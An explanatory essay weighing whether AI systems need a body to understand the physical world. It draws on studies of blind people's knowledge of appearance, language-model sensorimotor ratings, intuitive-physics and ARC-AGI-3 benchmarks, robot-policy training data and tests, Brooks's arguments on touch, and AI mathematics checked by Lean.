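A chemist needs her software to know that liquids spill and glass breaks, even if she doesn't care whether it thinks. According to the developmental claim, a mind can learn such things only through a body. On The Technium, Kelly supported this claim with the example of a two-year-old, who understands gravity, continuity, and cause and effect better than any AI of the time. But "understands" could mean that a system can say correctly that a dropped cup falls, notice that something is wrong in a video where the cup hangs in the air, or find out by experiment how an unfamiliar object behaves. Language models could say that a dropped cup falls well before they could reliably spot the error in such a video, so a test of one ability is a poor guide to another.

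### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke thought a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but might suppose that "yellow" was a texture. If he was right, nobody can learn through language what a missing sense would have shown them, and a program with no senses is unlikely to understand the physical world from text.

Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has tested Locke's idea. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35 people. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The table gives correlations between the piles, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Its last column is an index of how easily sighted people put each feature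 into words. The index is higher when they use few words and agree on them.

| Feature | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The blind participants knew a good deal about shape and texture but much less about colour. Sighted people consistently made piles by colour, such as white, pink, and black-and-white, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

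The last column makes this surprising. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer appearance from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it has fur and is shaped somewhat like a bird. This method fails when an animal's appearance doesn't follow from its kind. For example, only the sighted participants grouped hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs as having similar skin.

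Blind participants were also less precise about size. The two groups' average size rankings of 13 animals were almost identical, but agreement between individual rankings and a reference ranking averaged 50% for blind participants and 81% for sighted ones. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

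Touch could also explain part of this pattern. A blind child can learn something about shape and texture by handling a toy elephant or stroking a dog, but cannot learn colour that way, so colour is the best test of what language alone can teach. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), which the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes in detail, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults for a common colour of various objects, and how likely two randomly chosen examples of an object were to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another about the colours more than blind people did, but the groups did equally well on the second question. Both expected two fire engines to match more often than two pairs of trousers, and they gave similar reasons.

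Some blind participants thought polar bears were black to absorb heat in the cold. Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that polar bears do have black skin under their white fur. These participants had the wrong colour but a sensible idea of why an animal might be a particular colour. That knowledge is more useful than Locke expected, though it would not help someone recognise a polar bear by sight.

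A third study from the laboratory tested whether blind people use such reasoning to predict appearances. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, where bright colours help hold a child's attention, and an instruction manual, where they don't. The estimates of individual blind people correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. In both groups, estimates closely followed separate ratings of how much colour helps an object do its job. When explaining their answers about fairy tale books, a sighted participant mentioned the ones she owned, while a blind participant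 mentioned what catches a child's eye.

*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagreed more about which birds and mammals are alike than about places. It adds that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. A low correlation with the judgements of sighted city-dwellers can therefore mean that someone is using different information, which may be just as good, rather than making a mistake.

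These studies count against the view that knowledge about a sense always requires that sense. They cannot show that a mind could do without the senses altogether, because every participant had a body and a lifetime of using it. Direct experience also seems to matter for detail. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences*, asked 30 people blind from birth or early life and 30 sighted people to express concepts in silent gestures. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted participants for animals and for objects people don't handle, but just as often for objects people pick up and use.

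### What language models recover from text

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether language models trained only on text had learned how colours relate to one another. They placed colour samples in CIELAB, a standard space where the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look to people. They then compared those distances with the distances between the models' internal representations of the matching colour words. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

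The similar structure shows that the text contained information about the relations among colours and that the network retained it. It doesn't show that the network can identify a colour, let alone that it experiences one. The network could represent orange as lying between red and yellow without anything connecting "red" to the appearance of a tomato. Similarly, a map with no place names could show the distances between towns perfectly, but a traveller still couldn't tell which dot is Leeds. Chalmers accepts that a concept such as red can be partly sensory.

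In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether text-only models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, could connect words to a simple world from a few examples. They showed a model a few small grids, written as text, that illustrated the word "left", then tested whether it could apply "right" in a similar grid. They did the same with colours. The smaller models struggled, but the largest learned the concepts it was taught and correctly applied several others that it had not been shown. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a model which has learned the structure of a subject from text might need only a little data to connect it to the world. If so, a body or a camera could be a small addition at the end of training, and the years of experience that the developmental claim requires would be unnecessary. However, the grids were extremely simple, as were concepts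 like "left" and "right", so the result may not extend to more complex parts of the physical world.

These models are now several generations old. Later studies compared newer ones with people across much larger vocabularies, and the most thorough found a clear weakness in rating how people experience things through their senses and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini on about 4,442 words. The models rated each word on the same scales that thousands of people had used. Seven scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through each sense, including sensations from inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the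 body. For "flower", the models rated how much people experience flowers by smelling them and how much by using their torso.

For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales.

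GPT-4 and Gemini had both trained on images as well as text, and both improved on their text-only predecessors most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. This is weak evidence that pictures help, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and its makers have not published enough to separate the effects. The same uncertainty affects the study of colourful objects by Hauptman and colleagues, who also questioned a version of GPT-4 and found that its estimates correlated with individual people's at about 0.5. They describe that version, which accepted no pictures, as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as a model that learned from images.

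The low ratings could mean that the models lack knowledge of sensation and movement, or that they have it but use the scales badly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, provide some evidence for the second possibility. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on human ratings. They then compared how the model and people arranged words from a separate test set, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the model's ratings of movement.

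The fine-tuning used only numerical ratings from people, with no camera or limb, so some of the gap came from a lack of training on the task. But a version trained on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings improved much less, and its ratings of individual words were hardly closer to people's than before. If fine-tuning had given the model a general grasp of sensation, it should have carried over between formats. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, yet its vision ratings before fine-tuning had a slightly negative correlation with people's, so exposure to pictures evidently doesn't guarantee good answers to questions about seeing.

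By 2026, larger models had narrowed the gap on ratings without any such special training. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's. Two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.89 or so, which is the ceiling for the models.

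The models did far worse when Chlapanis and colleagues let them answer freely. Given an abstract noun such as "justice", people tend to mention situations and feelings, whereas the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions. The researchers counted how often each type of answer came up for each of 293 nouns. No model's pattern had a correlation above 0.37 with the human pattern, against a ceiling of about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to the human pattern, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

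This is good evidence that language models do not think about abstract words the way people do, but much weaker evidence that they don't know how the world works. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) explains that researchers look for such differences because a model with senses and a model without them can't be equally good models of the human mind if they represent concepts differently. An engineer who wants to know whether a beam will hold doesn't need a model of the human mind. A program could answer her correctly while listing unhuman associations for "beam". A test that measures agreement with people can even reward an error that most people share. Kelly's toddler example needs a different test, one with a right answer that depends on how objects behave.

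### Tests of intuitive physics

Developmental psychologists test babies who cannot yet speak by showing them seemingly impossible events. For example, a toy rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the toy is gone. Babies tend to look longer at this than at an ordinary outcome, which psychologists take as a sign that the babies expected something else. Babies do this in their first months, before they can crawl, so some of a toddler's knowledge may depend more on watching than on handling things.

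AI researchers have adapted the method to video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. It predicts a compressed description of the missing part, in a learned format, rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the flicker of leaves. The researchers played it matched videos of possible and impossible events and measured its prediction error. If the error is larger for the vanishing toy, the network in some sense expected the toy to persist.

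V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible events well above chance, particularly in tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. Even versions trained on a single week of video beat chance. Networks that predicted pixels did much worse, as did multimodal language models, which take in images or video and answer in words. The result undermines the developmental claim in its general form, because V-JEPA never touched anything or chose where to look. People with bodies did film the videos and point the cameras at things worth seeing, so a defender could argue that the network learned from their bodies. But that is a much weaker claim than saying that a network needs its own body.

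A harder test, *IntPhys 2* by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025), soon showed how limited this learning was. It used more complex computer-generated scenes to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep properties such as shape and colour, move along continuous paths, and do not pass through one another. People scored almost perfectly, while most of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Kelly's remark about continuity therefore still fairly described most AI systems in mid-2025, at least when they had to apply the idea to an unfamiliar scene. The four principles do not include gravity, the first item on his list.

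A multimodal language model that fails this test may still have learned that solid objects do not vanish, and be able to state this when asked. It usually receives only a selection of frames from a video, so it may miss the moment when an object disappears. It may also lose track of which object is which. Better vision or more video might solve either problem without a body. If even one system without a body passes, the ability does not require a body, but a hundred failures would show only that those systems had not learned it.

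The models that scored at chance in 2025 are also old for this field, so their scores are not good evidence of how models perform in late 2026. Another benchmark shows how quickly such a result can go out of date.

### Learning by acting, without a body

Watching alone may not teach a system what causes what, however much footage it sees. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, and somebody who only watched might conclude that the needle brings the rain. Pushing the needle down by hand on a fine day would show that it doesn't. Text and video include many records of other people's interventions, so a passive learner can learn a good deal about causes, but it can't choose the intervention that would answer its own question. This is the best reason to think a mind must act to understand cause and effect, but it only supports a need for interaction, which doesn't have to be physical.

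ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn by experimenting, without requiring it to have a body. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions, observe what changes, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games exclude language and specialised knowledge, so a model can't rely on what it has read. They run entirely in software, so the player doesn't need an arm, and each action takes only as long as the computer needs to update the game. The score measures how efficiently a system plays compared with people, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that it solved 30% of the games.

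When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI system, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). The paper's April revision reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on 3 September.

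Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that describes the state of the game to a model and passes its chosen moves back. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context, and a long game produces more history than is convenient to keep there, so the harness also affects which earlier moves and discoveries the model can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use its maker's own features for managing context, in this case OpenAI's. The Next Web (September 2026) stressed in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the gap between the scores is not progress over time.

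The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5 or Gemini, but the 99.9% score matters more for the developmental claim, because the question there is whether any system without a body can learn an unfamiliar world by acting in it. A program that manages its notes better still has no body. Both scores are far above those from March, when critics could reasonably have cited the benchmark as evidence that language models can't learn from experience.

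There are still reasons to be cautious about Astra's score. Developers had a little over five months between the benchmark's release and that score, and could have trained their models on its public sample games or on similar ones. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games are also far more orderly than a kitchen, because their rules are exact, the player sees the state of the game without noise, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Working out the rule for opening a door in such a game does not teach a player how hard to push a real door that sticks in wet weather.

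Kelly's statement that no AI knows cause and effect therefore no longer holds in general, since Astra can discover by experiment what its actions cause in a world it has never seen. Continuity is less settled. V-JEPA learned a good part of it from video alone, but most models could not apply it to complicated scenes in 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they can now. As for gravity, any recent chatbot can explain why a leaning stack of plates will fall. Judging from a photograph whether a particular stack will fall is harder, because the answer depends on weights and friction, which the picture may not show but a person there could test with a gentle push.

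## Whether physical skill requires physical practice

A waiter carrying a stack of plates corrects his balance many times between the kitchen and the table, and he probably couldn't explain how. Being able to explain why the stack might fall would not help him much. The developmental claim is most plausible for skills like this, because people acquire them by practising. But a machine might instead learn them from recordings of other people's practice or in a simulator, or it might have general knowledge good enough to work out each movement as needed.

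### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but could hardly give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain has a great deal of machinery for both that people never notice. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

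This explains why nobody could write down the rules for picking up a cup, but it doesn't show that a machine has to learn them through its own body. Another explanation for the paradox is that people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but recorded almost none of the muscle commands and fingertip pressures used in manual work. If missing recordings are the main obstacle, the paradox should weaken as recordings accumulate.

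Rodney Brooks, who led a robotics group at MIT and whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wanted to start from the body. Many robots of the time mapped a room internally and planned a route before moving. Brooks's 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, instead divided a robot's control system into "parallel activity producers" (quoted in Crawford's *Physical intelligence*), each connected directly to the world through perception and action. One might steer away from obstacles while another makes the robot wander. The approach's slogan, "the world is its own best model", meant that a robot able to look again doesn't need a stored description that may be out of date. Crawford's illustration is a Slinky, the spring toy that walks downstairs. Gravity, the stiffness of the spring and the size of the stairs produce its steps, without any computation.

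Brooks wanted to build up to human-level intelligence from this kind of competence, roughly as evolution had done. Language models instead learned to write fluently without any bodily competence. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) accepts that they work without the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need. His programme therefore fails as a general recipe for intelligence, but he may still be right about physical skill.

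### How a robot policy is made

Roboticists call the program that chooses a robot's movements a *policy*. The most common recent kind is a vision-language-action model, which developers make roughly as follows:

1. They start with a model pretrained on text and images from the web. It can already pick out a mug in a photograph and interpret "put the mug on the shelf".
2. They collect recordings that match camera images and an instruction with the movements a robot made at each moment.
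3. They train the model further to predict the recorded movements from the images and the instruction.
4. On a real robot, the model outputs a short burst of movement, and ordinary control software turns it into motor commands. The cameras then take new pictures and the cycle repeats.

Policies differ in how they represent movement. According to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), RT-2 encodes actions as tokens, the units language models use for pieces of words, so it produces a movement much as it would a sentence. The policy π0 adds a component that generates smooth, continuous motion. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* describes this design, a vision-language model joined to a part that generates snippets of action, as standard.

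The last step partly follows Brooks's slogan, since the robot looks again after every burst. The third step matters more for the developmental claim, because a person controlling the robot often did the physical practice that gave the policy its skill.

*LAPT-Scale* (2026) pretrained a policy on videos of people, then used 250 hours of recordings from a mixture of robots. Finally, it added 50 demonstrations for each of the original real-world tasks and 200 for each of the harder ones.

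### Where the practice comes from

In teleoperation, a person repeatedly steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera images and the movement of every joint. This records exact movements, but it is slow, and a policy trained to copy the operator has the same limitations as the operator. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of these: no sense of force at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no touch, and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. The equipment has become cheaper. A mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost, and another design lets people record demonstrations with a hand-held tool and no robot.

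Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, folding or stacking things. However, the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers is very hard to recover from two-dimensional video, which also doesn't record how hard people squeeze.

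Simulators can produce any amount of practice without breaking anything. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, says simulators work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but are notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces whose microscopic texture nobody has measured. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. If a simulated glass is slightly less slippery than a real one, the robot may learn a grip that works every time in the simulator but is too loose to hold the real glass.

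One remedy is to vary the simulated friction, weights and sizes at random, so that the policy must work across a range of conditions that hopefully includes the real ones. In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers to a requested position. The training took place entirely in simulation, but the policy worked on a real hand with cameras and no touch sensors. So simulated practice can be enough for a delicate skill, though this test used one hand and one block, far less variety than a robot would face in a kitchen.

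Robots can also learn from their own work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has machines that sort parcels. They drop one a few times an hour and call on a person for help. They have handled over 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data in four years. Goldberg wants more companies to start with narrow jobs like this, use conventional engineering where learning is not yet reliable, and expand into related skills as the data accumulates. But a general-purpose robot needs varied experience, and no general-purpose robots exist to collect it.

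### The 100,000-year gap

According to Goldberg's well-known estimate of the shortage, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings of remote-controlled robots he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, which had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

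He expects general-purpose robots eventually and doesn't offer this figure as a forecast. It depends on three assumptions: that a robot needs as much data as a language model, that an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of language data, and that collection never speeds up. The third is false. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports training on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings, which is more than 11 years. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours in a single year. Even if the world's stock had been only one year of data in 2025 and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 years of data by 2042.

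*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a reply to an earlier version of Goldberg's argument, tries to reduce the number directly. It sets a target of two trillion tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2, and assumes a robot yields ten useful tokens a second. At that rate, one robot working round the clock would need over 6,000 years. The post multiplies this by ten to account for idle and repetitive hours, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. Sharing the work among 1,000 robots reduces the time to 70 years. The post then assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for each year of robot data, divides by ten twice, and gets 0.7 years.

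The last step overcounts the data. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years, not 100, so the answer should be a little over three years. A rich company could still manage that, since running such a fleet for a year would cost around a billion dollars by the post's estimate. A more serious worry, which the author acknowledges, is that the hard part of robotics may be the contact between gripper and object. Simulation gets contact wrong and video doesn't show it, so neither could replace much robot data.

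Hours are also a crude measure of training data. Ambi's 22 years of parcel-sorting data is more than twenty times the size of the dataset Goldberg called the largest, but a machine can't learn to make a bed from any amount of parcel sorting.

### Getting by with little robot data

The assumption that a robot needs as much data as a language model also looks doubtful. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the successor to the video-prediction network that learned from footage that objects persist. Its developers trained one part of the new network on internet video, then kept that part fixed while they trained a second part on less than 62 hours of recordings of a remote-controlled arm, including failures. The second part learned to predict how a particular arm movement would change the scene.

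An operator gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the outcomes of hundreds of possible movements and repeatedly narrows the search to those whose outcomes look most like the picture. The arm makes the best movement, then the process repeats. Each movement takes 16 seconds of computing. The developers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then adjusted with data from the same type of arm.

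| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The developer reported these figures itself, from small samples. The team tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, and for the last two tasks it gave the system pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal. Even so, less than three days of robot recordings, along with a great deal of video, produced a usable but clumsy skill in rooms the system had not seen before.

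### What robots can do in unfamiliar settings

Company videos are poor evidence of skill, because a clip of a robot tidying a kitchen doesn't show how many attempts failed. Company test scores are better evidence, but the companies still have a stake in the results. Xiaomi, for example, reports 57.4% average success on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks. Independent testing mostly takes place in laboratories or simulators, and rarely in strangers' homes.

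The most careful real-world comparison of robot policies from 2025 is *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). Testers at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks and ran pairs of policies without knowing which was which. They tested seven policies in 4,284 trials. The winner was a version of π0 that some of the same researchers had helped to develop, although the blind testing makes favouritism unlikely. The main result is a ranking, so even the best policy may fail often. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost test on real robot arms, includes results for a simpler method called ACT, a small network that learns by imitating demonstrations. ACT succeeded in 18% of 50 trials under familiar conditions and 8% of 40 under unfamiliar ones.

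By autumn 2026 researchers were testing the developmental claim more directly with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which can control a robot arm without any additional training on robot actions. Given camera images, Astra writes the gripper's next position as numbers. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles using geometry, which requires no practice. But OpenAI may have included robot recordings in Astra's training data, so nobody outside the company can be sure that the model had no earlier training on robots.

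Zhou and colleagues ran more than 2,000 trials in simulation and on real robots. On the real robots, with no demonstrations to copy, Astra succeeded 40% of the time. It reliably picked up objects and put them elsewhere, but failed some more constrained tasks completely. It chose unsafe grips, specified movements the arm could not make and missed precise alignments. On a simulated benchmark that the team designed to require exact combinations of turning and moving, it scored 11.1%.

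In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot found the same unevenness in simulation. On ten tasks that mostly involved picking up the right object with one arm, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. π0.5, a later version of π0 trained on robot data but not on those tasks, succeeded in 18 of 50. On ten tasks from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that covers harder two-armed work such as folding clothes and building towers, Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 trials. When a π0.5 model trained for the benchmark proposed movements and Astra corrected them, they succeeded in 24 of 50. About 86% of the movements they carried out were π0.5's.

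The gap was wider with many-fingered hands. On ten tasks scored out of 100 for progress, Astra averaged 16.6, a trained policy 44.2, and the two together 61.6. Astra sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. It also tried five times to steer a walking robot through an obstacle course and never reached the end. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 requests to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator was paused during each request, but a real robot that started to fall would need a response in far less than 40 seconds.

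This pattern is consistent with Moravec's view. Astra can identify the object the instruction means and roughly where it should go, but it performs worse as the task depends more on contact, timing and coordination. Its success on simple tasks still counts against the strict developmental claim. If a model can move a cup to a shelf without having practised, at least some physical skill can come from general knowledge and seeing the result.

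*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) is more optimistic about the benchmarks. It concludes that Astra can score close to the maximum on many isolated tests if it has a well-designed harness, worked examples and a large enough budget for carrying out the task. It lists long tasks, recovery from failure, cost and safety among the remaining problems, and high scores on single tasks reveal little about any of these.

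### Brooks on touch

Brooks argues in a 2025 essay that the humanoid robots now in development will not become dexterous, however much their makers spend, because their training leaves out touch. He cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. When Brooks wrote the essay, the humanoid makers Tesla and Figure were relying on video of people at work, which does not record touch.

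He also argues that learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers already had ways to record the signal, send it elsewhere and present it so that another person could understand it. That earlier work, on telephones, cameras and writing, settled which information a learning system should receive. Nobody has done the same for touch, and no device records what a hand feels and plays it back to another hand.

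The match videos do not settle whether dexterity requires touch. The woman did light the match, and her fumbling partly reflects the sudden loss of a signal she had relied on when she learned the task. A robot that never had touch would learn to rely on its cameras from the start. OpenAI's hand did this and managed a task that most people would expect to need touch. Brooks accepts that robots without touch can fold towels and T-shirts, which need only a rough grip. These cases show that some dexterity is possible without touch, but they are too few and too narrow to refute his claim about general, human-like dexterity.

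Zhou and colleagues may have an answer to Brooks's argument about recording. They gave Astra readings from touch sensors and found that it could use them to correct its movements. If a general model can interpret such readings without much preparation, touch may not need decades of special engineering first. But because the readings helped, the result also supports Brooks's more basic point that touch is useful for physical skill.

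Scientific American reports that Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved. Both have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia supplies the computers that train robots, and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid firms for investors.

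Even if Brooks is right about touch, each robot may not need to practise for itself. He praises a device from MIT in which a person's gloved hand drives a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, while sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record what they touch. Recordings like these could be used to train other robots.

### Copying a skill

Every apprentice waiter has to learn to carry plates, but a robot's skill is stored in a file that can be copied to other robots. In tests by Atreya and colleagues, policies running on remote servers controlled robot arms at seven universities over the internet, with no retraining at each site. The V-JEPA 2 tests used identical software in both laboratories. These results support Kelly's suggestion that an AI might need a body only once and could then pass on what it had learned.

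"Once" has to mean something like once for each type of body, because those arms were all the same model. A reader of the post on robot data pointed out that a word is the same for every language model, but picking up the same object with a different robot is a different action. *LM-X* (2026) offers some evidence on how much skill carries over between robots. Its policy reached 80% success on two tasks, with 20 trials each, on a robot that had not appeared in its pretraining, but only after further training on those tasks. Small changes can matter even on the same model of arm, as V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to camera position shows.

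Kelly also imagined passing the learning on to minds with no body. A policy for folding towels would be useless to them, but V-JEPA 2's predictor might help, because a server with no arm can still run it to estimate what a movement would do.

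## Discovery and engineering where the test is a computation

A computer can check every line of a mathematical proof, whereas nobody can know whether a towel-folding policy works until a robot has tried it on towels. In fields with a computational check, an AI can make a proposal, learn whether it is right and try again, all inside a data centre. These fields provide the strongest case against the access claim, that a system must be able to act on the physical world to produce useful results.

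### How the loop works

In a *computational test*, a computer checks whether, or how well, a candidate meets a specification. The test needs no new measurement of the physical world. Such tests are most valuable where checking a candidate is much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

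| Candidate | What the computer does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Checks that each step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| Program | Runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs | How it behaves on inputs nobody tested |
| Algorithm | Counts its steps or times it | Whether the gain holds for other data and machines |
| Physical design | Runs it in a simulator | Whether the simulator matches reality |

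An AI system uses the test in a loop:

1. A language model writes a candidate.
2. The checker accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score, often with an error message or a case that failed.
3. The model revises the candidate, or a search program keeps the best candidates so far and asks for variations on them.
4. The loop ends when a candidate passes or the budget runs out.

The model can be wrong most of the time, because the test discards its mistakes. Each round takes only computing time.

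The usual checker for proofs is Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. It says that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean also applies fixed rules, whereas a language model is statistical, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake.

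### Mathematics from known answers to open problems

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. It consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best AI system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems at the launch in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced them with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set that September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

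The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of progress, though faulty problems can hardly explain most of it. A more important limitation is that the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so Tier 4 measures mathematical skill rather than discovery.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on open math problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 remained unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult. Each AI system had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Four of the five models Epoch tested solved none. The fifth, a pre-release version of Astra, solved two. It found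 a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, each in 15 or 16 hours.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought the number of solved problems to five. The original run and the later attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. However, the low score partly reflects the work of translating proofs into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

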